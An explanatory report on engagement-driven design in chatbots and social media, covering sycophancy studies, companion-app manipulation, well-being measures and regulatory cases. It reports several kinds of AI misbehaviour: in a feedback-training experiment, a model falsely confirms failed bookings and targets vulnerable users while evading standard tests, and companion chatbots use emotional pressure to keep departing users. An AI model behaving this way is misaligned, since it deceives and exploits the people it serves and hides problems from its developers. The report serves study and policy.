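In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had earlier worked with OpenAI on a study of users' well-being, found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better. It did less well when users described feeling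 addicted to chatbots.

It is harder to tell whether users ended up better off. After the release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. These figures can't show whether the release had an effect without matching counts for GPT-4o.

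Some users found GPT-5 cold and campaigned to get GPT-4o back. By mid-October, Altman had said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers could pick a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

That same month Turley declared a "Code Orange". He wrote to all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An attached memo set goals, including a 5 per cent increase in daily users by the end of the year.

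A faster app or better search might have met that target without any flattery. But the target came with a diagnosis that people weren't warming to the safer model, and a team given both has a reason to favour warmer candidates. The A/B test would then show which of those candidates brought people back. The investigation establishes that, six months after HH, managers were still setting goals using the metric that had favoured it, but not that the memo changed any model.

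### What models learn from a thumbs-up

Flattery is a fairly mild result of training on approval. Five months before HH, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried an extreme version of the method in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, talk to other language models playing users, which gave its responses a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They then trained the model on those ratings and repeated the cycle.

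Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted to hear that these were fine.

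The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible, mostly by giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent. The model learned to identify these users and encourage their worst ideas, while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer looking at averages would therefore have seen little wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change either.

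Two obvious fixes worked badly. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training material, though it could improve the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training stopped the chatbot from falsely confirming bookings, but it learned to talk people out of their trips instead.

The experiment used only simulated users, which its designers built to reward bad advice. Thumbs-up data was the only signal, whereas OpenAI uses it as one of many. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often commercial chatbots manipulate people, but they do show that a model can learn to single out vulnerable users without anyone asking it to.

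### Why people prefer the flattering version

Real people are less gullible than the simulated ones, but they do reward flattery. Cheng and colleagues published the final version of their study, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, in *Science* in March 2026. One experiment used the live conversations about real quarrels. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single response, and the effects were larger. Those who read the sycophantic response rated themselves 62 per cent more in the right in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other, and were 28 and 21 per cent less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about half of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

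Labelling a response as AI-generated or giving it a cooler tone would probably not make flattery less persuasive. The researchers told some participants that the response came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery swayed them just as much. Replacing warm wording with machine-like wording did not protect their judgment either.

The researchers suggest that people like these responses because validation supports their view of themselves without requiring anything of them. Participants also mistook validation for fairness. Cheng and colleagues reported in the earlier version that participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or honest about as often as the critical one. A thumbs-up from someone who makes this mistake shows that the response was welcome, but gives the developer very little information about whether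 the advice was sound.

The study had no neutral chatbot, which weakens the conclusion that frankness loses customers. People were 13 per cent more inclined to return to the flattering chatbot, but the other one had been instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A tactful chatbot that raised the sister's side of the story might lose fewer users, or none. Some companies defend agreeable chatbots as what customers want, but the study didn't test that claim against a tactful alternative.

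### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The clearest test of whether a companion chatbot does what its user wants is how it responds when the user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) began by checking whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found that they do in 11 to 23 per cent of conversations, depending on the service, and more often in long ones.

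The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye. PolyBuzz responded to the goodbye with some form of emotional manipulation 59 per cent of the time, Talkie 57 per cent, Replika 31 per cent, Character.AI 26.5 per cent and Chai 13.5 per cent. Flourish, which its maker presents as a wellness companion, never did. The often-cited average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish.

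To find out whether such responses work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot replied in one of six ways, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's response to the farewell | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
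| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

The widely quoted fourteenfold rise in engagement counts messages, and it looks dramatic partly because people who got the polite farewell sent almost none. The most effective trick kept people on the app for another minute and 22 seconds. Over millions of conversations, that would still show up in a company's figures.

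People who got the hint stayed out of curiosity. Elsewhere, many of the extra messages came from angry people telling the chatbot off, and others came from people being polite. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the user had repeated that they wanted to go.

In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. Needy and coercive responses did the most damage. An A/B test that ends with the session will therefore tend to favour the manipulative version, but the result might change if the developer followed users for several months.

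### Deliberate design or a side effect of training?

The audit doesn't prove that companies script these pleas. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as support for the view that design intent shapes behaviour. But on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI they picked popular characters at random, and users create the characters on Character.AI. A clingy goodbye could come from the character's script, or from a model that learned it from romantic fiction. Manipulation rates didn't clearly follow advertising either. Of the five apps that showed any manipulation, three carried ads, and these had the highest, second-highest and lowest rates.

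Fixed text in the interface is better evidence of intent than a model's behaviour, because training plays no part in it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* records that in 2025 Character.AI's account deletion screen warned users they would lose "the love that we shared". One person presumably wrote that warning and another approved it.

Researchers can identify a side effect by training the same model with and without one feature of its training and comparing the results. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) describes a test that put factual questions to a model before and after it was trained to sound warm. Each question was asked with and without a mistaken belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is X", to isolate the errors that the belief caused. The warm models made more of these errors. *Engagement-Optimized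 Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was stronger when users disclosed that they were vulnerable. A developer who asks only for warmth can therefore also get a model that agrees with users' mistakes, particularly with the users this may hurt most.

HH's sycophancy may have been unintended, since OpenAI's own rules discouraged it and the company had added the thumbs-up signal because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI chose to release HH after people on the responsible team had objected. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made the same point about chatbots trained to keep people coming back, saying that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

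This makes a company's intent less important to anyone trying to change a product. Proving intent takes internal memos, instructions and test results, which outsiders rarely have. It is easier to establish what a company measured before release and what it did once it knew of a problem. A required test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem in HH, which a ban on deliberate manipulation might not have covered.

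### Measurements published in 2026

Figures published in 2026 mostly describe 2025 models, so they are an imperfect guide to the chatbots people were using by the end of the year. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, between March and August 2025 and compared them with human advisers. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They did so for 47 per cent of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

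*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic colleagues, used privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It looked for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. Sycophancy was one way this could happen. In some conversations, Claude met elaborate stories of persecution with responses such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that people appeared to send unchanged, and some later regretted it. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though a rate of one in a thousand would still mean 1,000 cases a day across a million daily conversations.

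Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. These conversations' share of all rated conversations grew between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the researchers don't attribute the increase to them, because the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. *When AI Colludes* cautions that people who rate conversations are not typical users, and that the study could not confirm harm to anyone.

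The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, and it still sometimes scored the riskier response higher. Claude carried no advertising during the period they studied, so a developer can turn down advertisers and still have a problem with what its users reward.

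## Can benefit be measured well enough to design for?

A developer that stops training on thumbs-up ratings still needs a target, and engagement is the easiest one to fall back on, on the assumption that people use a product more when they like it more. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan assumed a platform that only wants to make its users happy, and showed that it can still make them worse off if it judges what they like by how much they use it. Similarly, a host who finds that a party guest has emptied a bowl of crisps can't tell from the bowl whether the guest would be glad of a refill or wishes the host had moved it out of reach.

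### More use, less value

The model gives each user two selves. The reflective self gets value from items such as posts or videos, and knows when it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it. If that item appeals, the user carries on before the reflective self can decide to stop. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
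- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the three economists and computer scientists call "moreishness".

The expected number of items in a session, T, and the net value to the user, S, are then:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

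The first term in each line covers the part of the session the user wanted. The second covers the part after the reflective self has finished, when each item brings no value and the user loses W. If S would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1, and a platform can change its content in two ways.

| Version (invented figures) | p | q | Items per session | Net value to user |
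|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 9/10 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest for longer | 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 7 |
| Hooks the impulsive self | 0.8 | 9/10 | 14 | 1 |

The two new versions would score equally well in an A/B test of session length. If the platform then kept raising p, engagement would climb until p passed 5/6, at which point S would fall below zero and the user would quit.

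Moreishness is one reason use can be a poor measure of value. Another is that a product can hold people longer by taking longer to give them what they came for, as when a series of instructional videos covers what one short video could, or a chatbot spreads an answer over three replies.

The model contains no data and leaves out habits that build up over time. It also assumes that the user's reflective self is right about what is good for the user, which is a poor fit for flattery. The woman who quarrelled with her sister thought about the chatbot's advice and approved of it, rather than losing control of how she spent her evening.

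### What to measure instead

The simplest alternative is to ask people how long they meant to stay. In the third row of the table, users would say they wanted 10 items, but the logs would show 14. The four extra items, which researchers call regretful use, equal p/(1 − p), so the company could work out that p is 0.8. Regretful use is helpful for diagnosis but is a bad design target, because an app that nobody opens would have none.

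Companies can also ask users whether they were satisfied and compare the answers with session length. According to *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, when satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, it is a sign that the content is valuable but hard to stop using. Another warning sign is when fewer people open the app but those who do stay longer. Surveys produce far less data than server logs, so they are better for checking whether engagement is a reliable measure than for replacing it.

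Asking the woman that same evening would not have caught the bad advice about her sister, but asking a month later might have. An expert reading the conversation could notice at once that the advice left out the sister's side, though the company would then depend on that expert's idea of good advice. Checking whether a task got done works well for a refund or a piece of code, but it works badly here because, if the task was to make the woman feel better, the flattering chatbot completed it.

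A long-running comparison group is the most convincing measure. The company leaves a random group of users on the old version for months and compares their lives, as well as their clicks, with everyone else's. The effects are small, so the groups must be large. A simple two-group comparison needs about 17,000 people in each group to answer the final survey if it is to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's scores). Few universities can run a study that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users easily could.

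### What OpenAI and MIT found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab applied some of these measures to ChatGPT in two linked studies. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. They also collected 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 from the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode and the rest from randomly chosen voice users.

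The two groups gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. The conversations were more revealing than the answers. Most heavy users almost never showed signs of emotional reliance, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide these people, just as averaging hid the few susceptible users in the thumbs-up experiment by Williams and colleagues.

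In the other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive or otherwise problematic use. In all, 981 people finished.

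Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The regression coefficients for daily time, in points on each questionnaire's scale, were 0.03 for loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), 0.10 for dependence (1 to 5) and −0.05 for contact with others (0 to 5). Loneliness at the start of the month was a much stronger predictor of loneliness at the end, with a coefficient of 0.88.

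This is weak evidence that chatbots make people lonely, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and not the time spent on it. Someone who has a bad month may withdraw from friends and also talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day doesn't account for a bad month that begins in the second week. A better test would randomly assign some people to use the chatbot less. In equivalent experiments with social media, people who gave it up were no less happy, and in some cases happier.

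The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays could explain why participants became slightly less lonely and less sociable, by an average of 0.02 points each. Three in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled did not finish, and 71.5 per cent of those who finished had never used a companion chatbot. The results therefore provide little evidence about the people campaigners worry about most.

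### Cooler voices, breaks and stopping points

The same trial offers evidence against making chatbots sound less human. With time held equal, people using either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text. The engaging voice lowered dependence by 0.11 points and the neutral one by 0.07. Among people who talked for longer, those using the neutral voice had more problematic use and less contact with others than those using text.

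People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Because the design caused the extra use, holding time equal in this comparison may make the engaging voice look safer than it is.

Fang and colleagues offer a plausible reason why a cool manner might backfire. Using classifiers, they found that the neutral voice failed to offer support in 12.6 per cent of messages, compared with 8.3 per cent for the engaging one. But the engaging voice ignored signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space in 14.2 per cent of messages, compared with 3.2 per cent for text. The instructions that created the two voices changed their words as well as their tone, so the trial can't separate the effects of wording and tone. Designers should probably remove specific behaviour, such as ignoring a user who wants to stop, before they remove warmth.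 The researchers also suggest a chatbot that grows more distant as someone's use increases and encourages them to spend time with other people, but they did not test one.

The two-selves model predicts that break reminders should help most where a product is hardest to put down. It treats a break as an item with no value that hooks nobody but gives the reflective self a chance to leave. Suppose the platform in the earlier table makes one item in ten a break, and a break never satisfies the user's wish for content. For the version that hooks the impulsive self, p falls to 0.72 and the net value of a session rises from 1 to about 1.3. For the original version, which hooked nobody, the net value drops from 5 to 3.9 because the breaks only interrupt. If many people leave as soon as they see a reminder, the company also learns that its product may be hard to put down. These predictions and figures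 come from the model rather than a trial.

A natural stopping point, such as a video that ends without starting another, also gives people a moment to reflect on whether to continue. Autoplay removes that moment. Yet turning autoplay off may achieve little if the screen then fills with thumbnails, since each one can prompt people to keep watching on impulse. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people left much sooner when the companion chatbot accepted their goodbye politely. Of the protective features discussed here, letting people leave has the clearest effect on behaviour, but the researchers did not follow users to see whether they were better off.

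### A test that developers can run before release

Waiting months for well-being results is too slow for a company that releases a new model every few weeks. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a quicker test in *EUDAIMONIA*. They first developed a design code with more than 30 psychologists, safety staff at AI companies and lawyers involved in cases over young users' deaths. Under the code, a chatbot should be open about not being human, should not manufacture intimacy or replace human relationships, and should not prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. An informed adult can override these defaults, for example by requesting role-play.

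To find realistic test cases, the researchers searched 1.4 million opening messages in English that people had sent to ChatGPT. A small model discarded most of them and stronger models examined the rest, which left 322. AI models then rewrote other real messages to make them more likely to provoke a violation, which added 647. Three older models answered every message, and any requirement that at least one of them broke became a check for that message, for a total of 3,147 checks. Claude Opus 4.6 judges the answers, and judges from two other companies ranked the models almost identically.

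| Model | Share of checks violated |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | about 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 28.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 (September 2026) | 13.8% |

Grok's developer, xAI, went from the worst score to the best in 19 months, so a company can improve this behaviour quickly. Greater ability alone did not produce the improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra beat Grok-4.7 on general benchmarks but scored lower here, and giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made no difference. Progress was also uneven, and even Grok-4.7 failed 53 per cent of the checks on whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI when someone treats it as a person. Across all 26 models tested, the most common failures were this one and chatbots offering themselves in place of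 human company, each at 63 per cent.

These rates don't show how often chatbots misbehave in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already caused at least one model to fail. They describe violations as precursors of harm and don't claim that any single response hurts anyone. The connection to harm is stronger for some requirements than for others. Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the rule against deferring to users, but the voice trial gives little support to the idea that a less human manner protects people.

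### What other targets cost in use

Social media researchers have gone further than chatbot researchers in measuring what a company would lose if it stopped targeting engagement. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. One set was the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm ranked highest in the user's feed, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The researchers then asked the users which of these tweets they wanted to see.

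People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political choices 0.18 lower. The algorithm's tweets were also considerably angrier. The researchers then built a feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, this problem largely went away.

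Nobody used the new feed, so the experiment can't show how much it would reduce the time people spend on Twitter. The company's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the engagement-based feed than on a chronological one, which suggests that the new feed would reduce it somewhat.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off directly. They recruited 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. For up to six months around the 2024 American election, some people kept their normal feeds and the others got one of five alternatives. The alternatives included promoting posts likely to appeal across political divides and adding news from reliable sources.

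| Outcome, average of the five alternatives | Change |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Gap in warmth toward own party and the other (100-point scale) | −1.5 points |
| Well-being | No effect found |

Use fell only slightly overall, and on X it rose. The fall in hostility was also small, but it equals two and a half years of growth in the gap, which had been widening by an average of 0.6 points a year. The extension worked only on desktop computers. If a platform made the same change for everyone, the effects could be larger or smaller once people began writing posts to suit the new algorithm.

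*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes a workshop where 18 specialists from major platforms and universities reached a similarly hopeful view. They believed that non-engagement signals can help both platforms and society, but that scarce, poor-quality data and complicated trade-offs make them hard to use at scale.

These experiments also make the paternalism objection more concrete. Giving people what they say they want respects their choices, but may leave them hearing less from political opponents. The feeds tested by Stray and colleagues reduced hostility between parties, which benefits other people, but users reported slightly worse experiences and were no happier. A company that adopted such a feed might be justified in asking users to accept a slightly worse experience for the good of society, but it could not honestly claim to be giving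 them what they want.

### Training a chatbot for the long term

In August 2026 Anderson and colleagues argued that AI companies should train at least one chatbot mode for long-term well-being. Their example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. After several weeks of hearing it, the person may have put off facing the truth, but a rater who sees one response at a time would never mark the answer down.

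Training for benefit is difficult because the result arrives long after the response that caused it. Anderson and colleagues propose three training signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first comes from scoring each response for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's point of view. The second comes from a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third comes from comparing whole conversations by their eventual results, and is used to train the chatbot to prefer those that left people with less regret.

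The paper proposes such a model but does not train one. Researchers would still have to confirm that the signals that are easy to collect are linked to well-being. The signals that are harder to collect require people to report back on their private lives, and those who reply may not be typical. The paper acknowledges that these follow-ups can be noisy and intrusive, and recommends that they be voluntary and collect as little information as possible.

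It also concedes a tension between choice and guidance. People who feel pushed tend to resist and may stop using the assistant. But an assistant that always defers to the user is no use as a coach, and people who follow only their immediate self-interest do not reliably end up better off. The proposed compromise is to let users choose the chatbot's role, as mentioned earlier, and overrule it, and to have the chatbot give a short reason whenever it disagrees.

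The two-selves model exposes a weakness in that compromise. Someone may choose the coach on a calm Sunday and switch it off on Tuesday night, just as it says something unwelcome. An instant override lets the impulsive self decide. Delaying the switch until the next day would protect the earlier choice while leaving the user in control, although it would be a bad idea for someone the coach was making more distressed. The mode can also achieve less because it is voluntary, since the people who most enjoy flattery have the least reason to turn it on.

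### Can developers game the targets?

Developers can improve their scores on these measures without helping people, and they may do so without meaning to. A company could reduce regretful use by driving away the people who regret it. A model trained to score well on follow-up surveys might learn to persuade people that they had grown, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to tell people falsely that their flights were booked. A developer could also train a chatbot to avoid a list of phrases so that it passes the checks in EUDAIMONIA, while leaving people just as dependent on it.

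Huang and colleagues guarded against this by keeping back 229 longer conversations when they published the opening messages in May 2026. In these conversations, ChatGPT's first reply had been fine but a later one had not. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, released four months later, had the lowest violation rates on the hidden conversations too, at 20.1 and 24.0 per cent, so memorising the published messages cannot fully explain their results. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to fourteenth in the longer conversations, mainly because it flattered people and imitated human speech more often as a conversation went on.

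Keeping a test secret protects it only while developers can't train on it, and companies will want to train on any measure that works. They would do better to keep at least one measure, such as the follow-up survey, out of training and use it only to decide whether a model is fit to release. Managers who compare dozens of candidate models on that survey will still tend to pick those that score well because of its flaws, but this happens far more slowly than when training rewards the survey score directly. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies rerun the same well-being tests after every major update and disclose what each mode is trained to achieve.

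## What did pressure on social media companies achieve?

In 2018, after two years of bad publicity, Facebook changed what its feed was built to maximise. Critics had blamed the company for spreading false news during the 2016 American election, and some of its former executives had accused it of exploiting people's attention. On 11 January Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Posts that friends and family were likely to discuss would rank above videos and articles that people watched or read passively. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Three weeks later he told investors that earlier changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users.

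Engineers had to turn "meaningful" into a number. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of internal documents, and the Wall Street Journal published the scoring system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, a photograph of a new baby that got 100 likes would score 100 points, and a post about immigration where ten people each left one substantial comment arguing with each other would score 300.

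Facebook's own researchers found that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the new feed rewarded attacks, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half to 80 per cent negative. The parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their tone, but the scoring system makes their account plausible. Facebook replied that a ranking change did not cause the world's divisions, and that many of them were growing long before it.

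The documents also revealed a second motive. Staff were worried that people had been commenting and posting less during 2017, and the new score rewarded both. Facebook gave up some usage time and pursued a different kind of engagement, under a name that suggested a benefit to users.

Facebook later reduced the weight it gave the angry emoji in ranking posts, in stages, and set it to zero in September 2020. According to documents that the Washington Post reported, people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and used Facebook as much as before. Publicity had led the company to change its target in 2018, but outsiders couldn't see the weights, so they couldn't ask for this correction sooner.

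### The advertising boycott of 2020

In June 2020 civil rights organisations, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook during July. More than 1,000 companies joined the campaign, called Stop Hate for Profit.

Facebook's revenue still rose to $21.5 billion between July and September, 22 per cent more than a year earlier. The company had millions of advertisers, most of them small businesses with few other ways to reach customers, and its 100 largest had supplied only 16 per cent of revenue in the previous quarter. Zuckerberg told employees that he would not change policy over a threat to a small part of the company's income, and that he expected the advertisers to return.

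Facebook changed some policies that summer and autumn. It began labelling newsworthy posts that it left up even though they broke its rules, banned more kinds of hateful advertising, and agreed with advertisers on common definitions of harmful content. It also created a senior civil rights position. These were real concessions, though the company was also under pressure from its own employees and an outside civil rights audit.

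Almost all of them concerned which posts Facebook would allow, as did most of the campaign's demands. The boycott is therefore a poor test of whether advertisers could force a company to stop maximising engagement. Advertisers dislike appearing next to racist posts, but they may not want to force that change, because they are paying for people's attention.

### Britain's children's code

The United Kingdom tried regulating design directly. Its Age Appropriate Design Code, known as the children's code, sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, issued the code and began enforcing it in September 2021. Services must put the child's best interests first, set privacy high by default and avoid nudging children into weaker settings. The code also warns against using children's data to keep them online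 through reward loops, continuous scrolling, notifications and autoplay.

Several companies announced changes in the weeks before enforcement began. YouTube turned autoplay off by default for under-18s. TikTok stopped sending notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9 p.m. and to 16- and 17-year-olds after 10 p.m. Instagram made new accounts for its youngest users private by default.

In a 2024 report for the Digital Futures for Children centre, Steve Wood, a former deputy information commissioner, counted 128 announced changes to children's privacy and safety at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024. The most in any year was 42, in 2021. That timing is the best evidence that the code had an effect, and coincidence is less likely because companies serving different markets made changes in the same few weeks.

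A count of announcements is limited because it gives a small new menu the same weight as turning off autoplay for every teenager, and because it depends on what companies chose to publicise. Wood had also helped run the regulator that wrote the code. The count shows that companies announced changes and shipped many of them, but not that children slept longer or felt better.

Even so, some of these changes reduced engagement by design, which the boycott did not achieve. For example, TikTok may lose visits by not sending notifications at 10 p.m. The code also applied to all the main competitors at once, so none of them lost teenagers to a rival by complying.

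### TikTok Lite and the Digital Services Act

In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users could earn points by watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, then exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. Within weeks the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended it two days later. In August TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round this commitment, and the Commission made both promises legally binding.

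The case took 105 days. It was also easy, because the programme was new, operated in two countries and paid people to keep watching. TikTok could give it up without changing the app that earned its money.

The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. It can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, but first it must issue preliminary findings and let the company see the evidence and reply.

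TikTok's main app has been much slower to change. The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024 and issued preliminary findings on addictive design in February 2026, covering infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll after a certain amount of use, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommendations. TikTok called the findings false and without merit and said it would challenge them. In July the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's protection of minors, as well as findings against Facebook and Instagram.

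On 6 November the European Commission turned to "rabbit holes". According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more someone watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. A single sad video may be harmless, but the Commission is concerned about the effect of seeing one after another.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. In the report, TikTok acknowledges that repeated videos on one theme can harm well-being even if each video follows its rules. Its main safeguard is a set of models that stop the feed from recommending too many similar videos. TikTok rates the wider group of risks that includes rabbit holes as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

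The evidence for that improvement is weak. TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the models that break up repetition act on videos that don't violate its rules, so removal counts don't show whether a teenager still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. Isola points out that the company measures how many people adopt the tools that users can operate themselves, rather than what those tools achieve.

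None of the findings against TikTok was final in early November 2026. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act had removed a peripheral rewards scheme in under four months, but a case about the feed was still unresolved after more than two and a half years. The eventual decision could matter a great deal, because other large platforms with similar feeds have the same duties. The EU also plans a Digital Fairness Act, which may require companies to let people switch off autoplay and infinite scroll.

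### New Mexico's case against Meta

Courts have extracted far larger sums than regulators have in this dispute. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023, and the case went to trial in two phases.

A jury first found that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jury estimated how many under-18s had used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them, and settled on 75,000 violations. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The verdict punished Meta for what it told users but didn't require it to change its products.

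The second phase was about the product. Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison but used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its output, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

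Some of the evidence came from Meta's files. A May 2020 presentation included a diagram with arrows from fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and from fewer sessions to less time spent. An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like".

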